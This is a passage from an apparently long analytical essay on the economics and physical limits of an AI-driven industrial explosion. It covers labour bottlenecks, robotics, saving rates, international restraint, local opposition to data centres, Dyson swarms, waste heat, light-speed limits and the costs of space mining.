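Some industrial tasks might still resist automation, but Binder argues that they would limit production later rather than at once. If people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it. That task would then have twenty times as many workers, so output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This is true even if tasks cannot replace each other at all (an elasticity of zero). The earlier formula gives no gain from making 95 per cent of tasks free in that case, because it leaves the freed workers idle. After the twentyfold rise, growth would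 slow to the combined rate at which the workforce expanded and people got better at the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti assume that people get better at such tasks by about 0.5 per cent a year.

### Workers who cannot move

The twentyfold figure assumes that every freed worker can do the remaining work as well as the people already doing it. Bara's model more realistically limits the labour available for each skill to the number of people who have it. The table shows Binder's example when only some of the freed workers can move to the remaining work, assuming that tasks cannot replace each other and that production would otherwise double every year.

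| Share of freed workers who can do the remaining tasks | Expansion before labour runs short | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20 times | 4.3 years |
| Half | 10.5 times | 3.4 years |
| One in ten | 2.9 times | 1.5 years |
| One in a hundred | 1.2 times | 3 months |
| None | no expansion | at once |

Present shortages suggest that the lower rows deserve attention. The United States has some 160 million workers, but turbine makers lack welders and machinists today because training takes time and most people with other jobs have no reason to switch. Full automation of other work would give them a reason, and AI tutors could shorten the training, but a former accountant would still need practice before welding a pressure vessel.

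Location is probably a smaller obstacle. A mine cannot move to where the workers live, but people can operate many machines from a distance. Operators have handled radioactive material by remote control since the late 1940s, and surgeons and underwater builders also use it. Remote control would help with tasks that a robot is physically able to do but lacks the judgement to do alone.

Law could be the most stubborn obstacle, because it can reserve a task for people with qualifications that others cannot gain quickly. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that checking AI's work will be the last bottleneck, because even if AI does 99 per cent of the work, the 1 per cent that consists of human oversight limits the rest. By Binder's arithmetic, that would allow a hundredfold expansion if everyone could become an inspector. But if only licensed engineers may approve a new power station,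 their number sets the limit, which could be reached within the first doubling.

Binder expects AI to have automated the final tasks by the time industry has grown twentyfold. This seems plausible for tasks that are merely difficult, since a vast number of AI researchers would have more than four years to work on them. But if only a tenth of the freed workers could move into the remaining tasks, the researchers would have a year and a half. Binder's reply therefore works well against the claim that a few human tasks would stop an industrial explosion before it began, but less well against the claim that they would interrupt it.

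### What robots can do in 2026

The number of tasks left to people depends mainly on what robots can do. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but engineers had to program every motion in advance, which was expensive. The expense was practical in car plants, which repeat the same weld thousands of times, but not for most work that varies from one hour to the next.

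AI is starting to fill the gap. According to Binder, current systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. They learn from recordings of people operating the robots remotely. Large language models can also direct robot arms and fly drones. Binder doesn't give speeds, error rates or costs for these examples, so they don't show whether a robot could keep up on a production line for a whole shift.

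The most reliable deployment figures are for mining, where driverless trucks still make up only about 2.4 per cent of the large machines in surface mines. Hauling is one of the easier jobs to automate because the trucks follow known routes on private roads, while repairing them is much less predictable.

Construction matters more than mining for the growth calculations, since it would make up about a fifth of output in the fastest-growing mix of industries. Binder's essay has less evidence about construction. Binder imagines self-driving excavators and cranes, but the essay's only example of machines already building things is human-operated submersibles used for underwater structures.

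Optimists disagree about what is still missing. Binder thinks that hardware is not the bottleneck, because amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. If people can do this much with such simple hands, better AI should make existing robots useful. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* argues that the software is nearly good enough and that ordinary hardware engineering now limits progress. The prostheses are good evidence that clumsy hands can do skilled work, but weaker evidence about cost, because a factory also needs hands that work quickly and last for years.

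Self-driving cars suggest that the last steps of automation can be slow. Jones notes that more than 20 years have passed since driverless cars completed a desert race organised by the American defence research agency DARPA in 2005. Most of the effort since then has gone into handling rare situations that the race did not include.

### Land and other fixed inputs

Full automation would remove human labour as a weak link, but land would stay scarce because robots cannot make more of it. The same arithmetic applies to any input in fixed supply. Suppose land accounts for 5 per cent of costs and everything else grows a thousandfold. If the elasticity of substitution between land and other inputs is one, output grows about 700-fold, so land hardly limits growth. If the elasticity is one half, output grows less than 20-fold.

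*When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) reconstructs how England escaped this limit. Until about 1600, wages rose only when the population fell, because more people on the same land meant less output per person. Productivity then began to improve. Between 1750 and 1800 the population grew by about 45 per cent. In medieval conditions that would have cut wages by more than a quarter, but they stagnated instead. After 1800, wages rose more in 60 years than they had in the previous 200.

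Land rents stayed nearly flat through this expansion. If the economy had still depended on land as heavily as before, they should have risen sharply. Coal most likely prevented this by supplying heat and power that had previously come from firewood and animal feed, which required forests and fields. Steam power spread in the same decades, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

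Coal helped to free production from land, and robots might free it from labour. But a solar economy would restore some of the dependence on land, because it would collect its energy from the surface. Covering all land with the plastic film described earlier would supply about 300 times present energy use, and leaving any fields or towns uncovered would reduce that figure.

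## Demand, saving and permission

Even with robots for every task and plenty of land, owners would build more factories only if somebody wanted what the factories made. If a household that now buys a car every ten years doubled its purchases annually, it would be buying one every other day after eleven years. Nobody wants that many cars, so demand for other things would have to sustain the growth.

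### Who would buy the output

Unmet demand for ordinary goods is large. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, before counting new luxuries such as custom-built mansions. An economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months, so after the initial build-up it would grow tenfold in about five and a half years. If people then wanted ten times as much again, growth could continue for only another five and a half years. Consumer demand alone could therefore support growth at this rate for perhaps a decade or two.

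In a fast-growing economy, many of the buyers would be other businesses. Steel mills and machine makers, for example, would sell to each other. But investors usually pay for a mill because they expect to sell its steel later, so most of this demand still ultimately depends on consumers. It is also more fragile than consumer demand. Suppose half of output goes into new capacity and consumer demand stops growing. Even if consumers buy as much as before, firms no longer need extra capacity, and the industries that build it lose most of their customers.

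Demand for energy likewise comes from demand for what it provides, such as heat and movement. Demand for computing is a better candidate for growth without limit, since buyers have kept finding uses for the extra transistors on each new generation of chips. But transistors also shrank, so this growth took little extra material. Demand for computing would require more mines and power stations only if it grew faster than chip efficiency.

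Weapons could absorb much more, because each state in an arms race wants to have more than its rival, and both cannot succeed. The race could continue until it reached physical limits. But weapons don't add to productive capacity, so a state preparing for a long race would first put most of its output into building factories.

Some owners might also want factories and robots for their own sake. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's interview with two economists, *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell* (2026), Imas considers the fear that automation would shrink the economy by taking away workers' incomes. That would require the owners of capital to reach a fixed limit on their spending and also refuse to invest the rest, which Imas thinks is very unlikely. Trammell adds that people who never tire of accumulating capital save the most, so in the long run they would own most of it.

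That process could be quick. If the owners of 1 per cent of all machines reinvested everything and their stock grew at a rate of 0.8 a year, while everyone else reinvested half and theirs grew at 0.4, the first group would own half of all machines in less than 12 years. In the past, heirs have squandered large fortunes and foundations have spent them. Imas expects satiation to matter in future too, because people usually accumulate wealth partly to win admiration, and then spend it. Trammell replies that some rich people already seem to be exceptions, and that others might accumulate wealth to gain political or religious influence. Investment demand could therefore long outlast consumer demand, but only if taxes and inheritance left such owners in control of their wealth.

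### From a maximum growth rate to an actual one

The maximum growth rate assumes that people reinvest everything. Economists usually use the Ramsey rule to estimate how much people would actually save. The rule describes a planner who weighs consumption now against more consumption later.

Let G be the maximum growth rate and g the actual one. A unit of output that the planner reinvests grows at the rate G. Meanwhile, the value of a unit of consumption falls for two reasons. People care less about later years, or fear they will not live to see them, which lowers its value at a rate ρ. They also become richer, which lowers its value at a rate ηg. The number η measures how fast extra consumption loses its appeal: when a person's consumption doubles, the value of a further unit halves if η is 1 and falls to a quarter if η is 2. On the best path, shifting a little consumption in either direction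 gains nothing, so G = ρ + ηg, and

g = (G − ρ)/η

*The AI Industrial Explosion* applies this rule to the growth rate after allowing for robots, poorer ores and construction delays. With round-the-clock operation, growth falls from 0.59 to 0.32 a year, and the doubling time rises from 1.2 to about 2.2 years. If machines never stopped, the doubling time would rise from nine months to 1.2 years. These results correspond to an η of about 1.5 and a ρ of about 0.1. In the round-the-clock case, the planner reinvests a little over half of the output left after replacing worn-out equipment.

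Both η and ρ are uncertain. Estimates of η range from about 1 to 2, and a survey of more than 200 economists found an average of 1.35. Raising η to 2 would lengthen the doubling time from 2.2 to 2.8 years. The value of ρ could matter more, since Binder warns that fast growth driven by autonomous AI might be dangerous. A planner who saw a one-in-four chance each year of losing everything would use a ρ of about 0.3, which gives a doubling time of 3.6 years. If the yearly risk reached about 45 per cent, the planner would have no reason to expand.

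Saving has less effect in the first few years, when the equipment industries limit growth. The transition model described earlier gives these times for expanding energy supply with round-the-clock operation.

| Share of GDP saved | Years to double, no delays | Years to double, half-year delays | Years to quadruple, half-year delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.4 | 4.1 | 6.0 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 4.3 | 6.6 |
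| 30% | 3.8 | 5.3 | 8.5 |

Without delays, energy supply would double in under six years even if people saved only 20 per cent. In the model, people who save 60 to 80 per cent are consuming more than low savers within a few years.

The exact figures are doubtful because economists estimated η from people whose incomes grow by a few per cent a year, and nobody has observed how people save when output doubles every two years. Binder doubts that any particular model of saving would apply. People could spend more because of attractive new products, or governments in a military race could force them to save.

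Trammell argues on the Dwarkesh Podcast that fast physical growth need not mean a high return on saving. The two go together in the usual models because those models have a single kind of output, which people can either consume or invest. But suppose one robot can turn into 100 robots within a year, while the price of robots falls by 99 per cent relative to the things people want to buy. The investor ends the year no richer. Owners who cared about consumption would then invest less than the Ramsey rule predicts, even though physical growth could be very fast.

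Low saving alone would hold growth to 3 per cent a year only if people reinvested as little as about a twentieth of net output. This is somewhat plausible, because Americans now reinvest less than a tenth of their output beyond replacing what wears out. But full automation would end the labour shortage that limits their investment. Low saving seems more likely to make doubling take two or three times as long than to keep growth at its present rate.

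### Whether restraint would last

People could also forbid rapid growth, but Binder thinks a ban would not last. If one American state banned the robots, investors would build in another. If the United States gave them up and China did not, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from building or importing robots.

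Suppose a country produces 1 per cent of the world's physical output and, once its build-up is complete, grows at a rate of 0.59 a year while all other countries grow at 0.03. It would overtake the rest of the world combined a little over eight years after the build-up ends. At the Ramsey rate of 0.32, this would take about 16 years.

But the calculation assumes that the country can make everything it needs. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson points out that no country today produces every essential good, and imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut output to a third. Davidson thinks a bloc with more than half of world output could lose that much and still outgrow everyone else. The United States and its allies already have more than half. A small country would be in a much weaker position, since it would need chips and chipmaking machines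 from the countries that had chosen restraint.

Binder's argument also requires that nobody stops the country by force, a possibility Davidson deliberately sets aside. Rivals would have time to act because the first doubling would take several years, and new mines and power stations are hard to hide. A large nuclear power might deter an attack, but most countries could not.

Finally, falling behind has to be bad enough that other governments would rather give up their restraint. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between Davidson and William MacAskill, suggests that an economy twice the size of its rival's might gain the equivalent of a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. But a country that waited could copy what others had developed, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. Forethought expects copying to be common, because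 most of the world's factories and workers are outside whichever country leads in AI. Copying makes waiting less harmful, but it also makes it harder to keep the robots out of any country.

History has examples on both sides. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023, while neighbouring France continued to get most of its electricity from reactors. Germany could do this because nuclear power did not make the French economy grow many times faster than the German one. Japan's experience in the nineteenth century is closer to Binder's case. Its rulers had tightly restricted foreign trade for more than two centuries when American warships arrived in 1853, and Japan was too weak to refuse the Americans' demands.

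Rivals have sometimes kept agreements for decades. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1972 to limit their defences against ballistic missiles, and it lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. Each side could check the other's installations by satellite. The Soviet Union also signed a ban on biological weapons that year, but secretly continued to develop them in laboratories that satellites could not see into.

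An agreement to limit automated industry would fall between these two cases. Satellite images can show a factory, but they can't easily show whether people or robots run it. A treaty would probably have to limit something visible, such as new power stations, so it would restrict ordinary industry too. Binder's argument is convincing against restraint by one great power alone, but weaker against joint restraint by the United States and China, because those two countries could make it very difficult for smaller ones to obtain chips and machinery.

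### Local consent in 2025 and 2026

Opposition to data centres in the United States shows how much local permission already matters. Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 UPDATE* (2025) estimates that opponents blocked or delayed $98 billion of projects in the second quarter of 2025. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 such projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in that quarter (Fortune, 2026). Opponents blocked or delayed another 45 projects, worth $68 billion, in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026).

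More than 300 cities, towns and counties have banned or paused data centre construction, and in July 2026 New York became the first state to pause permits for large data centres, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026). In November, voters in ten states favoured new limits in 40 of 41 local measures, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Many of these measures cap a site's power demand, typically at 25 megawatts, without banning data centres altogether. That cap still rules out the largest AI sites, such as the one in Louisiana for which Meta has arranged 7,000 megawatts. One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

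These restrictions have not stopped the industry. Large technology companies expected to spend $745 billion on capital projects in 2026, more than three times the value of the projects that opponents blocked or delayed in the first half of the year. The figures are not directly comparable, because a delayed project may still go ahead and its cost may be spread over many years. Opposition is only one cause of delay. Denning (2026), in *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance*, reports an estimate that perhaps half of the data centres due to open in 2026 will be late, and cites difficulty getting electricity as a big reason.

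Binder's prediction that builders would move next door therefore looks partly right so far. But moving gets harder as restrictions spread, and Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) notes that some governments now adopt them before anyone proposes a project. Companies can also pay for consent. The utility supplying Meta's Louisiana site expects the company's payments to save other customers $20 billion over 20 years. A fast-growing economy could afford much larger payments, though money would not satisfy people who object to losing farmland or jobs.

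Mining companies face similar opposition. In November 2023, after weeks of protests, Panama's Supreme Court struck down the contract for the Cobre Panamá copper mine, and the mine closed. It had been producing more than 300,000 tonnes a year, over 1 per cent of the world's mined copper. An economy that doubled every two years would need consent for far more mines and power stations than developers seek today.

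This would slow growth more under some kinds of rules than others. Between 2010 and 2018, American federal agencies took four and a half years on average to complete an environmental impact statement for a major project. If approvals were slow but unlimited in number, firms could apply early. With that delay, in an economy growing at 0.32 a year, they would have to seek approval for about four times the capacity they needed when they applied. A fixed quota would be much more restrictive. If authorities allowed new capacity equal to a tenth of today's industry each year, output would take ten years to double and ninety years to grow tenfold, no matter how fast robots could build.

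## How much energy and matter space would add

A fixed quota on new industry would slow growth anywhere, but the limits on sunlight and waste heat described earlier apply only to the Earth. The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, more than two billion times what the Earth intercepts. Growing by a factor of two billion takes about 31 doublings, so capturing the Sun's whole output would add only that many to the 13 that sunlight on Earth allows, for a total of 44.

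Industry has barely begun to use this supply. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, estimates that people have put very roughly 0.1 square kilometres of solar panels into orbit. Collecting a large share of the Sun's light would take either a planet's worth of material or a great many very thin collectors, so the energy available also depends on how much matter space can supply.

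### The matter within reach

The Sun holds 99.86 per cent of the solar system's mass. The four giant planets make up 96 per cent of the rest, according to *Mass Inventory of the Solar System Beyond the Sun* (Menichella, 2026). But the two largest, Jupiter and Saturn, are mostly hydrogen and helium, and their gravity makes it very hard to lift anything off them, so builders would start with smaller bodies.

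| Source | Mass (kg) | Plentiful | Scarce or hard to get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Earth asteroids | at most 4 × 10¹⁸ | Iron and rock, with water and carbon in some | Large deposits in one place |
| Main asteroid belt | 2.4 × 10²¹ | The same | Strong sunlight |
| Moon | 7.3 × 10²² | Oxygen, silicon, aluminium, calcium, iron, titanium | Carbon, nitrogen, hydrogen |
| Mercury | 3.3 × 10²³ | Oxygen, silicon, magnesium, aluminium, sulphur; iron in the core | Water away from the poles, iron near the surface |

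The figure for near-Earth asteroids comes from *What is a planet?*, which assumes that they are a representative sample of the main belt by mass. The figure is probably much too high, because four large objects hold 62 per cent of the belt's mass and no near-Earth asteroid is remotely as big. Near-Earth asteroids are numerous, though, with about 20,000 wider than 100 metres and some 10 million wider than 20 metres, according to *How Many Ore-Bearing Asteroids?* (2013).

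Some near-Earth asteroids contain water locked up in minerals, typically about 7 per cent by weight. *How Many Hydrated NEOs Are There?* (2018) estimates that the kilometre-sized ones that are easier to reach than the Moon's surface hold about 800 million tonnes of water in total, give or take 400 million. A larger asteroid, 1998 QE2, may hold as much on its own.

The Moon has plenty of metal but little of the carbon, nitrogen and hydrogen found in living things and plastics. *Lunar Resources* (Crawford, 2014) gives average concentrations in lunar soil of 124 parts per million for carbon, 81 for nitrogen and 46 for hydrogen, nearly all of it from the solar wind. Extracting these elements from a cubic metre of soil means heating it by about 720 °C, which takes about a billion joules and yields some 200 grams of carbon. That is about 5,000 MJ per kilogram of carbon, compared with 76 MJ per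 kilogram for aluminium on Earth, although a factory could recover part of the heat. Ice in permanently shadowed craters near the poles might be a better source of hydrogen.

Advocates of lunar mining often mention helium-3, a rare form of helium that fusion reactors might use as fuel. Crawford considers claims about its potential exaggerated, because lunar soil contains only about four parts per billion. A cubic metre of soil would yield about four billion joules of fusion energy, only four times the heat needed to extract the gas. The deuterium in Earth's oceans is a far larger fuel supply.

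Mercury is the richest of these sources, but most of its metal is in its core, under about 400 kilometres of rock. The core makes up 69 to 77 per cent of the planet's mass, while iron makes up only 1 to 2 per cent of the surface (Nittler, Chabot and colleagues, *The Chemical Composition of Mercury*, 2017). The surface has more carbon than the Moon's, probably about 1 per cent, and there is ice in shadowed craters at the poles. These measurements come from NASA's MESSENGER probe, whose instruments sensed at most the top few metres. The European and Japanese probe BepiColombo entered orbit around Mercury on 21 November 2026 (HotNews.ro, *După opt ani de drum, BepiColombo a intrat pe orbita*, 2026). It will map the surface in X-rays and infrared light (ESA, *Marking one year until BepiColombo reaches Mercury*).

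Most of this matter is made of elements that are already abundant on Earth, such as iron and aluminium. It is unclear whether space would relieve a shortage of copper. Hot water formed many of the Earth's ores, and Crawford notes that this process can't have operated on the Moon. Molten rock may have concentrated some metals there, but geologists don't know how much. The matter in space would be most useful for building things in space, above all solar collectors.

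### A swarm of solar collectors

In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with structures that captured all its light. Dyson later wrote that a solid shell, the form many people picture, is "mechanically impossible" (recounted in Smith 2021, *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere*). The practical version is a Dyson swarm, a cloud of separate collectors that each orbit the Sun. The collectors do not have to support one another, and builders can use the first ones while making the rest.

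A swarm would not catch all the Sun's light, because collectors on random orbits shade each other. If their total area equals that of a sphere at the same distance, Wright's formula gives a capture rate of 63 per cent, and doubling the area raises it to 86 per cent. At 63 per cent capture, with collectors that turn a third of the light into usable power, a swarm would deliver about a fifth of the Sun's output. This reduces the 44 doublings by only a little over two.

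Smith would build the first collectors on Mars, which is easier to reach and cooler than Mercury. But sunlight is 23 times weaker there than on Mercury, so each collector would need 23 times the area to produce the same power. This might be acceptable for a small swarm that supplied the Earth, but Mercury's stronger sunlight is a large advantage for a swarm that has to power its own growth.

### Taking Mercury apart

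The best-known scheme for building a Dyson swarm comes from *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013). The paper is about why we see no sign of aliens, and Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to show that a civilisation only somewhat more advanced than ours could spread between galaxies, with the swarm supplying the energy.

Machines first cover one square kilometre of Mercury with solar panels. Sunlight there delivers about 9,000 watts per square metre, and the panels turn a third of it into usable power, which gives 3 gigawatts (GW). A tenth of that power drives electromagnetic launchers that throw material off the planet. The rest is used to break down and process rock, or is lost. Each kilogram needs about 9 MJ to escape Mercury's gravity, so the launchers can lift 33 kilograms a second, or about a million tonnes a year.

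Half of this material becomes collectors weighing 3.92 kilograms per square metre, about as much as an iron sheet half a millimetre thick. A year's launches are enough for 134 square kilometres of collectors. Making the collectors and putting them in orbit takes five years, after which they beam power back to Mercury to lift more material.

With A at 134 a year and a lag τ of five years, the formula for construction lags given earlier, g = A × e^(−gτ), gives a growth rate of 0.98 a year and a doubling time of eight and a half months. Getting from one square kilometre to a full swarm takes 55 doublings. Allowing for the slow start, the launchers would finish after about 36 years. Armstrong and Sandberg get 31 years and 85 days, perhaps because Mercury's gravity weakens as the planet shrinks. Most of the mass leaves Mercury in the last four years.

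| Change to the scheme | Doubling time | Time to dismantle Mercury |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 months | 36 years |
| Each collector lifts a tenth as much | 13.5 months | 59 years |
| Each collector lifts a hundredth as much | 2.3 years | 126 years |
| Collectors take one year to enter service | 2.3 months | 10 years |
| Collectors take ten years to enter service | 15 months | 63 years |

Errors in the efficiency figures therefore matter little. The assumed efficiency of one-third is also modest, since Wright estimates a theoretical limit of about 95 per cent for a complete swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun.

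The scheme's treatment of machinery is weaker. The first square kilometre of panels would be useless without a mine that handles a million tonnes a year, a launcher, and a factory that produces half a million tonnes of collectors. That equipment would also have to double every eight and a half months, but the scheme makes no separate allowance for building it. If the equipment took a year to copy itself, like the automated economy on Earth, 55 doublings would take 55 years. Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge that the early factories would also have to work with little iron.

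They assume that "any task that can be performed, can be automated", which on Mercury would mean full automation with no supplier to deliver a missing part. They point to a 1980 NASA design for a self-copying lunar factory. But Robert Freitas's self-copying space probe, designed the same year, would have needed 500 years to make a copy, mostly because it gathered fuel slowly. Nobody has built a factory that can copy itself even on Earth, so a doubling time of months on Mercury is a conjecture.

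### Heat on Mercury's surface

The most serious objection concerns heat. By the end of the scheme, a large part of the Sun's output would reach Mercury, which has a seventh of the Earth's surface area. thequantummilkman's blog post *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* calculates that if all of the Sun's power turned into heat there, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 K to radiate it away. Mirrors alone could not heat the surface that much, because focused sunlight cannot make anything hotter than the Sun's own surface, but converting the light into electricity and beaming the power removes that restriction.

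No machine could work at such temperatures. The material with the highest melting point, a compound of tantalum, hafnium and carbon, melts at around 4,000 K, and much of Mercury's rock would melt at around 2,000 K. The power miners could use therefore depends on how hot they let the surface get. The table uses the blog post's generous assumption that the heat released on the planet by lifting material only equals the energy of the lift itself. The last column is for collectors that weigh 100 grams per square metre, like the solar film described earlier, and assumes half of the mined material is usable.

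| Surface temperature | Time to lift all of Mercury | Time to lift enough for a thin swarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 13,500 years | 570 years |
| 2,000 K | 840 years | 35 years |
| 3,000 K | 170 years | 7 years |
| 4,000 K | 53 years | 2 years |

Armstrong and Sandberg use only a tenth of the power for lifting. If the other nine-tenths became heat on the planet, all the times in the table would be nine times longer. Even 1,000 K is far too hot for ordinary motors and electronics, so dismantling the whole planet in 31 years looks impossible with this method.

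A swarm does not need the whole planet, however. Armstrong and Sandberg derived their 3.92 kilograms per square metre from Mercury's mass, but they expect the real structure to be a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a frame of struts. If the film were iron, it would take about a thousandth of Mercury's mass, not counting the struts. Builders could also process the rock in orbit, where the heat would not warm the mine, or use asteroids, which can shed heat more easily because they have weak gravity and are spread out. The main belt has enough mass for more than half of a swarm at 100 grams per square metre, if nearly all of that mass were usable. Heat therefore rules out the published timetable, but a swarm could still be built, which might take decades or centuries depending on how light the collectors could be.

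### Radiators

Moving industry into space would avoid warming the Earth, but the machines would still have to get rid of their heat. Air and water carry heat away from machines on Earth, while in space it can leave only as radiation, at the rate set by the Stefan–Boltzmann law.

At 300 K, about room temperature, an ideal black surface radiates 459 watts per square metre, so a flat panel that radiates from both sides sheds 918. Getting rid of 1 GW, the output of a large power station, then takes

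10⁹ / 918 ≈ 1.09 million square metres

or about 1.1 square kilometres of panel. This assumes that the whole panel is at 300 K and that neither side faces the Sun, a planet or another warm machine. Real panels would need to be larger. The required area falls with the fourth power of temperature, so doubling the temperature cuts it to a sixteenth.

| Radiator temperature | Panel area for 1 GW |
|---|---|
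| 250 K | 2.3 km² |
| 300 K | 1.1 km² |
| 400 K | 0.34 km² |
| 600 K | 0.07 km² |
| 1,000 K | 0.009 km² |

Furnaces could use small, hot radiators, but today's computer chips have to stay much cooler and so need large ones. At 300 K, radiating 20 terawatts of heat, equal to the world's present energy use, would take about 22,000 square kilometres of panel, roughly the area of Wales.

In space, power stations that run on heat face a trade-off. A colder radiator lets the engine turn more of its heat into work, but it needs more area to shed the same amount of heat. For an ideal engine, the radiator area per watt of work is smallest when the radiator's absolute temperature is three-quarters that of the heat source, and the engine then turns only a quarter of the heat into work. Engineers designing for space would therefore accept less efficient engines than they would on Earth.

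A complete swarm has the same problem on a larger scale, since it must radiate all the energy it absorbs through its outer surface. At the Earth's distance from the Sun it would settle at about 394 K, or 121 °C, and at Mercury's distance at about 630 K. To stay at 300 K, it would have to be 1.7 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, which would require three times the area of a swarm at the Earth's distance.

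Wright shows that making a swarm colder soon stops being worthwhile. Halving the energy it wastes takes 16 times as much material. For computing at Landauer's limit, where colder machines need less energy per operation, doubling the material of a large swarm gives only about 20 per cent more computation. When material is scarce, collectors are best placed as close to the Sun as they can survive. Unlike on Earth, where the radiating area cannot grow, heat in space sets no fixed limit, but it increases the material needed per watt.

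### The speed of light

An economy that used all of the Sun's output would have to reach other stars to keep growing. Suppose it uses every star within a distance R, and that the stars supply an average power ρ for each unit of volume. Its total power is

P = (4/3)πR³ρ

When R grows by 1 per cent, P grows by about 3 per cent, so the growth rate of P is three times the growth rate of R. The edge cannot move outwards faster than light, at speed c, which means that

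growth rate ≤ 3c/R

This limit falls as the economy grows. Growth at a steady rate r must end by the time R reaches 3c/r, or 3/r light-years if r is an annual rate. Nachtrieb and Smith use this condition to calculate when exponential growth would have to stop.

| Growth rate per year | Time to use the Sun's whole output | Distance at which light speed stops growth | Time until then |
|---|---|---|---|
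| 1% | 3,060 years | 300 light-years | 4,360 years |
| 3% | 1,020 years | 100 light-years | 1,340 years |
| 15% | 204 years | 20 light-years | 237 years |
| 69% (doubling yearly) | 44 years | 4.3 light-years | 45 years |

At 15 per cent growth, the other stars would add only 33 years, or seven doublings. (Nachtrieb and Smith's discussion suggests 333 years in total, but it uses a rounded figure that does not match their calculation.) An economy that doubled every year would have to slow down almost as soon as it was using all of the Sun's power, because its next doubling would need another Sun's worth of power within a year and the nearest other star is more than four light-years away.

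Expansion could continue after that, but not exponentially. If the edge of the settled region moved outwards at the speed of light for a time t, total power would grow in proportion to t³ and the growth rate would be 3/t. Growth could be at most 3 per cent a year after a century of expansion, and 0.3 per cent after a thousand years. It would slow further once the edge passed the top and bottom of the Milky Way's disc, which is about a thousand light-years thick near the Sun. The region would also be a single economy only in a loose sense, since sending a message to a star 100 light-years away and getting a reply would take two centuries.

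The expansion of the universe sets the final limit on the energy and matter available from space, because it carries distant galaxies away too fast for anything to reach them. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes launched at half the speed of light could reach about 116 million galaxies, and probes launched at 99 per cent of the speed of light about 4.1 billion. Launching the probes would take a Dyson swarm's output for no more than six hours if each carried a 30-gram machine that could copy itself, but for up to 11,400 years if the machine weighed 500 tonnes. If all 4.1 billion galaxies had as many stars as the Milky Way, and every star were as bright as the Sun, capturing their output would allow about 70 doublings beyond the Sun's output, spread over billions of years.

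## What it would cost to use resources in space

The first machines to use the energy and matter in space will have to come from Earth. Launching a kilogram to low Earth orbit costs between $1,500 and $2,900, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?* At $1,500 a kilogram, launching a tonne costs about as much as buying 150 tonnes of copper. Whether this is worth paying for depends on what people want from space, because metals, power, computing and factories would relieve different limits on Earth.

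Imported metal would relieve a shortage of ore but add waste heat. Anything that falls to Earth from deep space arrives at a speed of at least 11.2 kilometres a second. At that speed each kilogram carries about 63 MJ of kinetic energy, which becomes heat in the atmosphere. That is about three times what steelmakers worldwide use on average to make a kilogram of steel. Importing as much steel as the world now makes each year, nearly 2 billion tonnes, would release about 120 EJ, or almost a fifth of the world's present energy use. Imports therefore make sense mainly for metals that people need in small amounts.

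Satellites could instead beam solar power to the ground. This would save land but still warm the planet. NASA's *Space-Based Solar Power* (2024) estimates that two designs for 2050 would cost 61 cents and $1.59 per kilowatt-hour, compared with 2 to 5 cents for power generated on the ground. Under very favourable assumptions, the cheaper design would cost a few cents. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the power in orbit by putting Google's computers there too.

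Computing is the easiest work to move to space, since its results weigh nothing and its heat stays there. The interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* gives the example of AI researchers that run on orbiting chips and send drug designs back to Earth. Factories that stayed in space would also avoid Earth's limits on land and heat, but people on Earth would receive only the products worth shipping down.

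### Mining asteroids for Earth

NASA's OSIRIS-REx probe brought back about 122 grams of the asteroid Bennu in 2023. The mission cost about $1.2 billion, or roughly $10 million a gram. It was a scientific mission, and a mining company would have to return far more material per dollar.

A simple formula shows how much more. Let L be the price of launching a kilogram to low orbit and B the cost of building a kilogram of mining equipment. Suppose that each kilogram sent to an asteroid needs two kilograms of propellant, so three kilograms have to reach orbit. Investors wait five years for their money and want 8 per cent a year, which multiplies the cost by 1.47. If each kilogram of equipment delivers R kilograms of metal to Earth during its life, the break-even price per kilogram is

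1.47 × (3L + B) / R

| Launch price per kg | Building cost per kg | Break-even price if R = 1 | Break-even price if R = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | $50,000 | $80,000 | $800 |
| $100 | $50,000 | $74,000 | $740 |
| $100 | $1,000 | $1,900 | $19 |

Cheap rockets alone would do little to lower the cost of using resources in space, because the spacecraft costs much more than its launch. Copper sells for about $10 a kilogram, so mining it in space would not be profitable even in the best of these cases.

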